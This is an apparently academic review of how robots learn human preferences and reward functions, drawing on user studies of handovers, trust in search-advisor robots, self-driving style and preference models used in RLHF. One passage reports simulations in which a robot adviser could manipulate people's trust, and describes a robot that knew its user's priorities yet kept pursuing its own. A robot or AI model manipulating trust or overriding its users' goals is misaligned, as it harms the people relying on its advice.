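The features in the user study came from autoencoders, neural networks that compress each motion into a few numbers and can approximately rebuild the motion from them. These numbers have no names like "speed" or "height". The researchers trained one autoencoder on 1,000 handovers and another on 1,500 gestures.

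Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 taught both robots their own preferences. They used each method for five minutes, in varying order and with a different object or emotion each time, and then filled in a questionnaire. After trying all three methods on a robot, they ranked them. These are the averages over both robots:

| | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived adaptation (0 to 8) | 4.48 | 4.69 | 5.18 |
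| Ease of use (0 to 8) | 5.13 | 4.87 | 5.50 |
| Overall ranking (0 = worst, 2 = best) | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.48 |

Participants rated the combined method as significantly more adaptive than information gain (p = .009) and CMA-ES (p = .033), and ranked it above both (p = .009 and .022). The test statistic for the ranking comparison with information gain was 0, which implies that no participant placed information gain higher when the rankings for the two robots were combined. On ease of use, the combined method significantly outscored only CMA-ES (p = .016), which fits the idea that people struggle to rank behaviours that look alike. Information gain ranked last overall, but not significantly below CMA-ES (p = .438).

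Participants taught their own goals, so there is no reference reward, and nobody knows how well any of the three methods learned what these 14 people wanted. The evidence of good learning therefore comes from simulated users, while the poor ratings come from real ones. Simulated users' preferences are an exact weighted sum of the features. Real preferences about a sad gesture may not fit six numbers from an autoencoder, so a method that learns simulated preferences well could learn real ones badly.

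The sessions were also much shorter than the simulated ones, in which simulated users ranked 30 sets of four. Watching three 9-second handovers took 27 seconds, so a participant could rank at most 11 sets in five minutes, even without pausing to think. Gestures took 5 seconds each, which allowed at most 20 sets.

Tung and colleagues avoided the gap between simulation and people by assigning participants a goal. Testing on held-back rankings, as Wilde and colleagues did with held-back queries, would have narrowed the gap while letting participants keep their own goals.

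### What people mean when they say a robot adapted

People who say a robot adapted may be reporting what it showed them rather than what it learned. The wording of the questionnaire supports this interpretation. Its four statements are that, because of the participant's interaction with it, the robot has developed its skills, changed its behaviour, become more competent, and developed its intelligence. None of them mentions whether the robot ended up doing what the participant wanted. The answers were almost interchangeable (Cronbach's alpha of .97), so people did not distinguish a change in behaviour from a gain in competence.

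The scale comes from research on a different question. In *Can a robot be perceived as a developing creature?*, Lee, Park and Song (2005) gave 40 people a month with AIBO, Sony's robot dog. Some had a version that developed over time and others had a fully matured one. People found the developing version more lifelike and felt more strongly that they were in the presence of a social being. A robot may score low for adaptation because it already has all its abilities, so a low score need not mean that it is bad at its job.

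Displayed quality doesn't fully explain the ratings, however, because they don't closely follow the quality figures. In the simulation with 4 features, quality rises by .74 from information gain to CMA-ES and by only .08 from CMA-ES to the combined method. Perceived adaptation rises less in the first step (0.21, far from significant at p = .797) than in the second (0.49). The simulation suggests that CMA-ES showed people far better behaviours than information gain did, yet they rated it as hardly more adaptive.

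Dennler and colleagues suggest that people made mistakes when ranking CMA-ES's similar candidates, and that these mistakes steered the search towards worse behaviours. If so, the behaviours improved less for the participants than for the simulated users. Alternatively, the behaviours may have improved without people noticing, since a small improvement is hard to spot among three nearly identical handovers. Both explanations are consistent with the idea that people report a robot as adapting when its behaviours get better and differ enough for the improvement to be visible. Ease of teaching may also have influenced the other ratings, since participants also rated the combined method the easiest to use. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because nobody measured the quality of the behaviours its participants saw.

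Other experiments show more directly that such ratings can change without any learning. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Engagement Communication on Learning from Demonstration* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2020), people watched a simulated instructor demonstrate body movements to a simulated humanoid robot. In some conditions the robot turned its attention to the moving limb, roughly imitated the instructor, or did both. In another it stood still. No robot ran a learning algorithm, but people judged the attentive and imitating robots to be more capable learners than the still one and expected more from them. Imitation had a stronger effect than attention, and the two together had the strongest. When the robot imitated, people also thought the demonstrations were more suitable, although their quality was the same throughout. Participants judged the robot mid-lesson, without seeing any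 results, so the study shows what people infer from behaviour when they have little other evidence.

Ratings on the adaptation scale may also depend partly on how involved the person felt, since the scale includes the phrase "because of my interaction with it". Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, assigned people to teach a virtual healthcare robot interactively or to supervise it. The experimenters controlled the robot's improvement over 15 trials, from frequent mistakes to almost none, but the interactive teachers attributed more of the improvement to themselves than the supervisors did.

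There is also evidence that people can judge learning accurately. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), observers watched one robot learn to find an exit and another learn to push a box, at several stages of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). Observers thought the first robot learned faster early on and the second learned faster later, which matched the robots' actual learning curves. But these robots were acting on what they had learned so far, so their behaviour showed how much they had learned. A robot that picks its queries by information gain shows, by design, something other than its best behaviour, so judging its learning by its behaviour gives the wrong answer.

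Separately displaying what a robot has learned can improve its ratings. In an experiment reported in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, people corrected a robot arm in a chair-assembly task and rated it a better learner when a monitor, or an augmented-reality headset with a haptic wristband, showed what it had learned. The displays may also have helped people choose better corrections, in which case some of the higher rating would reflect better learning.

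Dennler and colleagues gave participants a simple display of this kind, a "View Predicted Best" button that played the behaviour with the highest reward under the robot's current estimate. A participant who pressed it often would have seen what the information-gain robot had learned, whatever its queries looked like. Neither paper reports how often people used the button. If they used it regularly and still thought that the robot had not adapted, perhaps it had learned their preferences badly, and the simulations would be a poor guide to this study. If they rarely used it, the low ratings are weak evidence about how well the robot learned. Asking participants to rate the predicted best behaviour, as Habibian and colleagues did, would have resolved much of this uncertainty.

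### Whether the experience matters in its own right

Dennler and colleagues chose to have people rate ease of use and perceived adaptation because they regard these as two of the main factors that determine whether people use a system at all. For example, a robot that could learn someone's preferences in 30 rankings is of little use if that person gives up after five. The researchers also argue that earlier work concentrated on the final behaviour and neglected the process of teaching, but they do not treat the ratings as a substitute for a reward score.

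This is plausible, but the study did not test it. Everyone taught for a fixed five minutes, so nobody could stop early out of impatience. The closest evidence suggests the opposite. Habibian and colleagues found that people answered more queries from the robot that hid what it had learned, although volunteers in a laboratory have little reason to stop early.

In the 2026 version, Dennler and colleagues add that an unintuitive process leads people to give noisy answers, which slows learning. That argument applies more to CMA-ES than to information gain, whose queries are easy to tell apart. In the study, people found information gain slightly easier to use than CMA-ES, but the difference was not significant (p = .434).

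A stronger argument is that people are already using a physical robot while they teach it. Thirty rankings of three handovers mean 90 handovers, and somebody with limited mobility who relies on the arm has to sit through all of them. If the behaviours are no better than random, the person has a worse experience, which quality measures directly and a regret score computed from the final behaviour leaves out. Whether better handovers during teaching justify a slightly worse estimate of the person's preferences depends on how long they will live with the result, since the estimate affects every later handover.

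With enough features, there may be no trade-off between learning people's preferences and showing them good behaviours. CMA-ES-IG did better at both in the simulations with 16 and 32 features, and Dennler and colleagues point out that commercial recommendation systems have used hundreds. A user study at that scale, with an assigned goal, could test whether the learning advantage holds for real people, who see far fewer behaviours than the simulated users did.

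## A search robot that adopted its user's priorities

The robots in the studies above learned a person's preferences and then adopted them as their own goals. Bhat, Shi, Lyons and Yang (2023) separated these two steps in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, using two robots that estimated how much a person cared about safety compared with speed. One adopted the person's priorities and the other kept its own. When the robots began without a good estimate of people's priorities, participants trusted the adopting robot far more and felt more successful with it, but their measured performance did not differ significantly between the two robots.

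### Safety against time

Participants played a soldier searching 40 sites in a simulated town for gunmen. Before each site, a drone reported the chance of a threat, and a robot adviser recommended either going straight in or using an armoured robot for protection. The armoured robot took about 15 seconds to deploy, but a soldier who went in without it lost 5 points of health if there was a threat inside. Participants always made the final choice, and afterwards rated their trust in the advice on a slider. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), a book chapter that re-presents one of the study's two experiments, adds that each mission had a 25-minute limit and that 23 of the 40 sites held threats.

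The reward function has two features, health lost and time lost, and their weights add up to 1:

$$R = -w_h \times \text{health cost} - (1 - w_h) \times \text{time cost}$$

In the chapter's simulations, meeting a threat unprotected and deploying the armoured robot each carry a penalty of 10. Someone with a health weight of 0.8 should deploy the robot whenever the chance of a threat exceeds 25%, and someone with a weight of 0.6 whenever it exceeds 67%. At a weight of 0.5, the robot is never worth deploying, because even a certain threat only makes the two options equal.

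The robot learned from whether people followed its advice. Its model assumes that a person follows the advice outright with a probability equal to their trust, $t$, and otherwise makes their own noisy-rational choice. If $q$ is the probability that this choice happens to match the advice, then

$$P(\text{follow}) = t + (1 - t)\,q \qquad P(\text{reject}) = (1 - t)(1 - q)$$

Someone who follows the advice may share the robot's priorities or simply trust it, so a rejection is usually more informative about the person's priorities. Suppose the robot recommends going in unprotected despite a 90% chance of a threat, and assigns equal probability to the person's health weight being 0.8 or 0.3. With the costs above and $\beta = 1$, a rejection raises the probability that the weight is 0.8 to 99%, however much the person trusts the robot. If the person follows the advice, the probability that the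 weight is 0.3 rises to 66% when trust is 0.5, but only to 53% when trust is 0.9.

### Three robots and two starting points

Each participant completed one mission with each of three robots, in varying order:

- The non-learner assumed that the person had the same weights as itself.
- The learning-only robot (the paper's "non-adaptive learner") estimated the person's weights and used them to predict trust and choices, but its advice still served its own fixed weights.
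- The adopting robot (the "adaptive learner") also estimated the person's weights, and then replaced its own weights with them.

In Experiment 1, with 30 students, the learning robots started from an estimate of the average person's priorities, which leaned towards saving health. The estimate came from people's choices in an earlier version of the game, which Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) describe in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*. In Experiment 2, with 24 other students, the learning robots started by treating every health weight as equally likely.

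| | Non-learner | Learning-only | Adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: good starting estimate** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Choices that matched the advice (of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **Experiment 2: no starting estimate** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
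| Choices that matched the advice (of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

In Experiment 2, participants rated the adopting robot significantly higher than both other robots on trust, agreement and intended reliance. They also rated their own performance higher with it (p = .044 against the non-learner and p = .037 against the learning-only robot). This performance rating is the NASA-TLX item on how successful participants felt, so it doesn't measure whether the robot had understood their priorities. In Experiment 1, only intended reliance differed significantly between the robots.

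The starting estimate seems to have affected more than just the learning. Average trust also differed for the non-learner, at 0.73 in Experiment 1 and 0.42 in Experiment 2, probably because the researchers also used the starting estimate to set the robots' own fixed weights. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, an earlier report on 12 participants, confirms that they did so for the starting estimate that treats every weight as equally likely. The average of that distribution is 0.5. With the simulation's costs, a robot with this weight never has a reason of its own to recommend the armoured robot, even though more than half of the sites held threats.

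Experiment 2 therefore compared the adopting robot with fixed goals that probably suited few participants. In Experiment 1 the fixed goals suited most people, and adopting each person's priorities brought no measurable benefit. Bhat and Shi point out that their participants were alike, so the average was a good guess for everyone. In a more varied population, the average would fit fewer people and adapting would help more.

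The one significant difference in Experiment 1 went against the adopting robot, which people were less willing to rely on than the non-learner (p = .012). Bhat and Shi suggest that even slight adaptation made it less predictable. *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with average trust of 3.20 in a fine-tuned agent and 3.54 in the original, and also mentions the difficulty of combining personalization with predictability. Another possibility is that the adopting robot replaced a good average with a noisier estimate from one person's 40 choices. It could also be luck, because seven independent tests have a 30% chance of producing at least one significant result when nothing is going on. (The paper's seven measures overlap, so the true figure is probably lower.)

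### What the performance score measured

Before each mission, participants moved a slider to show how much they cared about saving health compared with saving time. The researchers used that stated preference, $\hat{w}_h$, to score the result:

$$\text{performance} = \hat{w}_h \times \%\,\text{health left} + (1 - \hat{w}_h) \times \%\,\text{time left}$$

Without such weights, a robot can lose points for serving its user well. Suppose one mission ends with 80% of health and 10% of time left, and another with 50% of each. For someone with a health weight of 0.8, the first mission scores 66 and the second 50. For someone with a health weight of 0.3, the first scores 31 and the second still scores 50. With equal weights for everyone, the second mission would score 50 and the first 45, so a robot that helped the health-first person achieve the first outcome would appear to have made the result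 worse.

The extreme case is an experiment in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017), in which 51 people used a joystick to have a robot arm clear two bottles from a table. Each person chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then defined the other bottle as the better choice, worth 11 points instead of 10. This imitates a situation in which the robot knows something the user doesn't, such as that one bottle is too heavy.

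When the robot followed the user, 15 of 17 people went for their own bottle in all three trials. That group had the worst performance and the highest trust ratings. A robot that always took the other bottle had a perfect score, but users trusted it significantly less than a compromise robot, which insisted on the better bottle only if the user seemed willing to switch. The compromise robot's trust ratings were not significantly below those of the robot that followed the user. Because the score was deliberately set against the user's choice, the low score of the robot that followed users does not show whether it understood them.

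Bhat and Shi's score did include participants' priorities, so the lack of a clear improvement in Experiment 2 needs another explanation. In their 2024 chapter, Bhat and colleagues suggest that people usually had enough information to decide for themselves and behaved much the same with all three robots. If so, the score measures the participants' decisions rather than the quality of the advice. Suppose someone with a health weight of 0.7 rejects advice to go in unprotected at 12 sites, each with a 70% chance of a threat. If the soldier starts with 100 points of health, following that advice would have lowered performance by about 26 points, but none of this loss appears in the score because the participant overruled the robot.

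A reward-recovery score would have revealed the bad advice, because the score depends on what the robot would do or recommend, whether or not anyone follows it. The researchers could have calculated each recommendation's expected reward under the participant's weights and compared it with that of the better of the two options. This comparison measures the regret of each recommendation and needs no new data.

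A reward-recovery score needs a reference reward, and the slider setting must be converted before it can serve as one. Deploying the armoured robot uses 1% of the mission time, while an unprotected encounter takes away 5% of the soldier's health (again assuming 100 points at the start). Someone who sets the slider exactly in the middle therefore gets the best performance score by deploying the robot whenever the chance of a threat exceeds 20%. A robot that watched this person and used the simulation's costs would infer a health weight of 0.83. Compared with the slider's 0.5, that looks like a large weight error, even though the robot would have predicted the person's choices perfectly.

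The performance results are also compatible with a real improvement. In Experiment 2, the adopting robot's average score was 5.7 points higher than the non-learner's. If participants' scores with the two robots correlated at 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −2 to 13 points. In Experiment 1, the difference was almost the same size in the opposite direction, which makes a consistent effect less likely. The University of Michigan's *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024), a press release about the study, says that team performance improved, but the paper supports that only for perceived performance.

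### Learning a goal and adopting it

Participants trusted the learning-only robot hardly more than the non-learner, and their choices matched its advice about as often. Its advice could differ slightly because it had a better basis for predicting how the person would react. It might recommend the armoured robot at a dangerous site to keep enough trust for later. But the advice was still based on the robot's own weights, so participants could notice little difference.

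If the learning-only and adopting robots learned equally well, they would have the same weight error and alignment score. Their regret would differ only if researchers computed it from the advice the robots gave.

The learning-only robot may even have estimated its users' priorities more accurately. In Experiment 2, participants rejected its advice at about 11 of the 40 sites, compared with 4 for the adopting robot, and in the robots' model a rejection is usually stronger evidence of a user's priorities than an acceptance. Bhat and Shi do not report how accurate either robot's estimates were. The best evidence that the adopting robot learned something is that its advice matched 89% of participants' choices. Some of those matches could have come from participants trusting the robot, but if people behaved much the same with every robot, the advice must have moved towards their choices.

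Habibian and colleagues' participants hesitated to deploy a robot that would probably have served them well. But low trust in the learning-only robot was justified, because the robot had information about what people wanted and still pursued something else. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* discusses earlier simulations, based on a different model of human behaviour, in which a robot could manipulate people's trust. The newer model avoids this as long as the robot and the person have the same values, which the learning-only robot and its user do not.

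### Trust in advice that people already agree with

Participants may have trusted the adopting robot mainly because it recommended what they would have done anyway. That trust is still useful when the adviser knows more than the person. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models a person who consults an AI adviser only when unsure, and who then follows its advice as often as it has matched their own judgment in cases where they felt confident.

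Suppose that a person who is unsure follows an adviser as often as the adviser agrees with the person's confident judgments. Suppose also that in the unsure cases the adviser is right 90% of the time and the person 60%. With 72% agreement, the person ends up right in 82% of the unsure cases, and with 89% agreement, in 87%. The two agreement rates are taken from the learning-only and adopting robots for illustration. In the search game, the drone's report left participants with less need for help, so extra trust could do little to improve their results.

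In the same model, an adviser trained to match people's confident judgments will also match their confident mistakes. Amin and colleagues prove that a single model generally cannot be best at both agreeing with people and correcting them. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) found a related problem with explanations. Participants wrongly complied more often with an agent that gave them the kind of explanation they preferred than with one that also considered their performance (p = .02).

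Shared priorities don't guarantee trust either. In the 2024 chapter's simulations, a mismatch in priorities reduced trust only when threats were common. When threats were rare, even a very cautious robot advising a very cautious person lost that person's trust. The robot recommended protection because a threat was possible, but the simulated person judged each recommendation by its outcome, and at most sites using the armoured robot had only added time.

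## When demonstrations and choices do not show what a person wants

Bhat and Shi's search robot inferred people's priorities from whether they followed its advice, while other robots in these studies inferred them from demonstrations, corrections or choices between motions. All of these methods assume that people act on their goals apart from random mistakes. But people also depart from their goals systematically, so a robot can learn a reward function that explains everything a person did and still behave in a way that person dislikes.

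### Riding in a car that drives like you

Engineers often train self-driving cars on human driving. According to Basu's *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, this implicitly assumes that the demonstrations represent optimal driving. To personalise such a car, engineers would infer a reward function from the owner's driving. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested whether owners would like the result. They expected that many would not, because being a passenger feels different from driving.

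Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile simulated route with 14 tasks, such as changing lanes when the car ahead slowed down. They used a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. Later, they returned as passengers and went through some of the same tasks in four self-driving cars. One car replayed the student's own driving and another replayed a different participant's. The other two replayed driving the researchers had recorded, one aggressive and one defensive. Students rated each car from 1 to 7 for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

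The students did not know that one of the cars drove like them. In a pilot, some people had recognised their own driving from quirks that the simulator caused, such as stopping too early because the brake was stiff, so the researchers adjusted the brakes and steering, smoothed out some of the wobble within the lane, changed the scenery, and shuffled the order of the tasks and cars.

The cars in this study did not learn anything. The replay shows roughly what a car would do if it had learned to imitate its owner almost perfectly, so poor learning cannot explain why some students preferred another car.

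Basu and colleagues scored how defensive each driving style was, using features such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns. Students preferred cars that drove significantly more defensively than they did themselves (p = .012). The average difference was about a third of the standard deviation of the differences. The test treated each student's four tasks as separate observations, so the p value is probably too small.

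Nine of the 15 students preferred a different style from their own on at least one task, which implies that the other six preferred their own every time. Someone picking at random among four cars would choose their own every time only once in 256 attempts. Many students therefore did like their own driving.

The preference for defensive cars was significant on only two of the four tasks. On one of the others, the supposedly defensive car drove slightly more aggressively than the average student, so people had little chance to choose anything more cautious. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that they learned which of a few options people liked best, not which driving style people wanted.

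Depending on the task, 80 to 93% of students preferred the car that they thought drove most like them, and the defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated at .86 with that of the style they thought was theirs. But 46 to 67% were wrong about which car drove most like them, compared with the 75% expected from guessing, and the style they thought was theirs correlated at only .40 with their actual style. One student complained that a car left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably", when it was replaying that student's own driving.

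### A perfect score against the wrong reference

A simple example shows what this could do to a reward-recovery score. A woman drives 1.5 seconds behind the car in front, but as a passenger she would like a gap of 2.5 seconds. If $g$ is the gap, her two reward functions might be

$$R_{\text{driving}} = -(g - 1.5)^2 \qquad R_{\text{riding}} = -(g - 2.5)^2$$

A car that learns from her demonstrations recovers the first function exactly. If researchers use it as the reference reward, the car has a weight error of 0, an alignment score of 1 and a regret of 0. Under the second function, the car's regret is 1, the same as if it had kept a gap of 3.5 seconds.

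Testing the car on more of her driving would not reveal the problem, because it would predict that driving perfectly too. Held-back choices like those in Wilde and colleagues' study could reveal it if she made them as a passenger. Her rating of a ride is better evidence than any of the perfect scores because she gives it as a passenger, which is how she will use the car. Basu and colleagues conclude that people can demonstrate how they drive but perhaps not how they want to be driven, so the car needs other kinds of input.

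One option is to learn from what people do while the car is driving. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, note that the evidence on whether drivers want a car to drive the way they do is still mixed. They also criticise earlier work for scoring personalised systems by how well they imitate manual driving, without asking drivers if they are satisfied. Their system controls only the car's speed, and drivers can override it with the pedals or change the set speed.

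The system does not simply copy what the driver did with the pedals, because people tend to react late and then overreact. It shifts the start of each correction to an earlier point on the road and averages the result with its existing plan:

$$v_{\text{new}} = \frac{v_{\text{planned}} + v_{\text{driver}}}{2}$$

If the system plans to drive at 80 km/h and the driver speeds up to 100, it next plans for 90. A driver who really wanted 90 can leave the pedals alone, while one who wanted 100 can speed up again, which raises the plan to 95. Letting the system continue therefore also counts as evidence of the speed the driver wants.

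In a moving simulator, 43 regular users of driver assistance tried the ordinary system and then the adaptive one. Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and the share of driving time affected by new interventions fell from 55% to 23%. The adaptive system always came second, so practice may have contributed to both changes. The study also did not test a version that copied drivers exactly, so it does not show that averaging was better than imitation.

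### Choices that contradict the reference reward

Asking people to choose between two behaviours avoids one difficulty with demonstrations, because people can choose a driving style that they would never use themselves. But their choices may not follow the reference reward either. In *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), five volunteers taught a simulated robot arm to open a window by choosing between short clips of its movements. Each clip's total reference reward appeared above it as a guide for close cases.

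In comparisons like the one illustrated in the paper, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total score. Cao and colleagues explain that a high-scoring clip can still look clumsy or indirect. The reference reward depends on how close the window handle is to its open position and the robot's hand is to the handle. It has no term for how smoothly or directly the arm moves, so a volunteer who cares about that will sometimes prefer the lower-scoring clip. The paper does not report how often this happened. Displaying the totals may have made it rarer by encouraging unsure volunteers to pick the higher-scoring clip.

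Whether these choices were mistakes depends on what the robot is for. If opening the window is all that matters, a preference for graceful movement is noise, and the volunteers' answers were still good enough for the robot to learn the task. If the robot will work in someone's kitchen, clumsiness may be part of what that person wants to avoid, in which case the reference reward is incomplete.

Most of Cao and colleagues' experiments could not reveal this problem because they used a simulated teacher that chose according to the reference reward. In a drawer task in *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), robots earned less reference reward after learning from people's answers than after learning from simulated answers to the same 300 queries, although the confidence intervals overlapped. Even a clear gap would not have shown that the people taught badly, because the simulated answers came from the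 same reward used for scoring.

Another possible explanation for the volunteers' choices is that people judge the robot's decisions instead of adding up the reward within each clip. The robot can earn a lot of reward in a clip because its hand happens to start near the handle, even if it then moves badly. If its hand starts far away, it may earn little even though every movement is sensible.

### What the software assumes about a choice

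Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, showed why this distinction matters. Most earlier research assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead prefer the clip with the better decisions, measured by how much future reward the robot has thrown away:

$$\text{lost value} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\text{reward in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\right]$$

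$V^*$ is the most reward the robot could still earn from a given situation. Knox and colleagues call this the regret of a clip, but it differs from the regret score used elsewhere in these studies, which measures the harm done by following a learned reward.

In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In another clip, a car that was already close to the wall escapes with a scrape. If a crash costs 10 points and a scrape costs 1, the figures are:

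| | Heading for a crash | Escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | 0 | −1 |
| Best possible reward from the start | 0 | −1 |
| Best possible reward from the end | −10 | 0 |
| Lost value | 10 | 0 |

With $\beta = 1$, the total-reward model predicts that only 27% of people will prefer the escape. The lost-value model predicts that nearly everyone will, which seems much more plausible. The scrape is the only rewarded or penalised event in either clip, so if people consistently choose the escape, software that assumes the total-reward model infers that they like scraping walls. Software that assumes the lost-value model would reach the right conclusion from the same answers.

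Knox and colleagues tested the two models on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who had first learned the rules and rewards of a delivery game. The lost-value model predicted the choices somewhat better, with an average prediction loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. At these losses, the lost-value model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the total-reward model and 50% for guessing, so neither model predicted individual choices well.

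The difference had more effect on what the software learned. The lost-value model more often led to nearly optimal deliveries when the sets of answers were small. With larger sets, both models did, though the lost-value model usually had a slight advantage. The researchers had collected some of the answers to help the total-reward model, which without them did worse than random driving.

The two models agree if both clips start in the same place, continue until the task ends, and involve no chance events. The choice between them therefore matters less for studies like the coffee-carrying ones, where people compare complete motions, than for studies that use short clips. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids the problem in one experiment by simulating preferences between complete runs. However, comparing complete runs makes it harder for the software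 to work out which part of a run made it better.

### Beliefs about what the robot can do

In the lost-value model, people judge a decision by what a perfect robot could do next. But someone watching a learning robot may expect it to make mistakes. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but not for one that sometimes swerves.

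In one experiment, some participants watched a video of a simulated car driving safely, and others watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed a faster and a more cautious version of the same legal drive. People who had seen the crashes chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen the safe driving (p = .015). A randomly chosen person from the crash group would show more cautious preferences than a randomly chosen person from the safe-driving group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half.

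The analysis included 46 people per group and only the answers they felt extremely confident about. Neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video. Still, a short video can apparently change people's answers even though their desire to arrive quickly presumably stays the same. Software that does not account for their beliefs would infer that the people who saw the crashes care less about time.

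Those people may still be giving the robot good advice. In simulations with a robot that chose half its moves at random, labels from a teacher who knew this led to an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 from a teacher who expected no random moves. When the robot made no random moves, the teacher who expected none did better (7.92 against 3.47). However, that teacher also did best when the robot chose a tenth of its moves at random.

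Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, studied beliefs about the ground a robot moves on. Their 211 participants helped a character called Elfie plan routes to a cookie across a grid full of holes. The researchers randomly assigned each participant maps whose appearance suggested either ice or dry grass. They also randomly varied whether participants read that the ground was stable or that Elfie could slip into a hole from a neighbouring tile. The goal stayed the same throughout. Participants never saw Elfie move, so they could not find out whether the warning was true.

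Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip, then gave feedback by choosing between routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and blocking a route with obstacles so that Elfie had to replan. The researchers measured how closely the resulting routes resembled the best routes on slippery ground and on stable ground.

The warning moved people's routes about one standard deviation towards the best ones for slippery ground. Changes in the slipping ratings statistically account for roughly 56% of this effect on grass and 33% on ice. The effect did not differ significantly between the kinds of feedback, so replacing choices with corrections would not remove the problem.

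Detours of this size make sense from the participant's point of view. In the researchers' model, each step loses 1 point, a fall loses 100, and Elfie has a one-in-three chance of slipping from a slippery tile next to a hole. Crossing three such tiles gives Elfie a 70% chance of falling, so a six-step detour is worth taking. If the ground is actually stable, the detour gains nothing. Software that assumes the participant knows this may infer a preference for longer routes or a dislike of edges, and the robot would then take similar detours elsewhere.

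Some of the effect may come from the wording. Shaheen and colleagues tried to describe the ground without telling people what to do, but one message began with "BE CAREFUL" and the other with "Relax". These words could have made people more or less cautious regardless of what they believed about slipping. The experiment also used a simple game and drastically different instructions, so the size of the effect may be different when people teach a physical robot.

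### When the rating is wrong too

Someone who wrongly believes that the ground is slippery will probably be pleased with a robot that takes detours. Asking the person will not reveal the mistake, because the same false belief produces both the bad teaching and the good rating. A reference reward that counts the number of steps and falls on the real ground will reveal it. The objective score is better evidence here, whereas the passenger's rating was better evidence in the driving example.

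People can also be wrong about themselves. The students in Basu and colleagues' study may have recognised what they thought was their own style and preferred it because it felt familiar. Or they may have liked a car first and then assumed that it drove like them, since most people think of themselves as sensible drivers. They gave both ratings in the same interview, so the strong correlation fits either explanation. If familiarity was the cause, telling passengers that a car has learned from them might raise its rating without any change in its driving. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), a simulator study of how cars position themselves in the lane, lends some support to the idea that people want a style they believe is theirs, and cites evidence that most drivers cannot classify their own style.

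An overall rating can include things that have little to do with the learned behaviour. In Schwager and colleagues' study, 40 of the 43 drivers rated the adaptive system's speeds higher than the ordinary system's, but only 34 were more satisfied with it overall. Several said they had marked it down because it did not explain its speeds. For example, it might display a set speed of 70 km/h but drive at another speed it had learned from them. A researcher who saw only the overall ratings might have concluded that the system had learned these drivers' preferences badly, although they liked the speeds it chose.

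Basu and colleagues' simulator did not move, so passengers could not feel hard braking or fast turns and might have judged the same cars differently on a road. Preferences may also change as people get used to being driven. The lane-position study raises the possibility that passengers will accept more aggressive driving once they trust the technology. Schwager and colleagues' sessions lasted only an hour, including the briefing and questionnaires, and drivers were still making corrections at the end, though less often.

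## When objective scores disagree with one another

A reference reward can leave out what a person cares about, for example when someone does not want to be driven the way they drive. Even if it captured the person's wishes perfectly, researchers would still have to choose a score, and that choice can determine which of two robots appears to have learned better. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) reviewed the commonly used scores in *Do we use the Right Measure?* and found that most fall into two classes.

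Parameter-based scores, such as weight error and the alignment score, depend only on the weights, not on the planner, which is the software that turns weights into a motion. Reward-based scores, such as regret and relative reward, measure how good the planner's motion is in a particular scene.

### Two estimates with the same alignment score

In one of Wilde and Alonso-Mora's examples, a vehicle drives to a goal at constant speed and can take tighter or wider turns. The features are the path's length and its jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes and is used as a proxy for discomfort. Both lower the reward, so all rewards are negative and the best is closest to zero. The user cares about both features equally, with weights of (0.5, 0.5). Estimate A, (0.4, 0.6), puts too much weight on smoothness, and estimate B, (0.6, 0.4), puts too much on a short path.

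| | Alignment score | Reward, first goal | Regret, first goal | Reward, second goal | Regret, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's weights | 1 | −5.84 | 0 | −3.39 | 0 |
| Estimate A | 0.98 | −5.92 | 0.08 | −3.56 | 0.17 |
| Estimate B | 0.98 | −6.36 | 0.52 | −3.39 | 0 |

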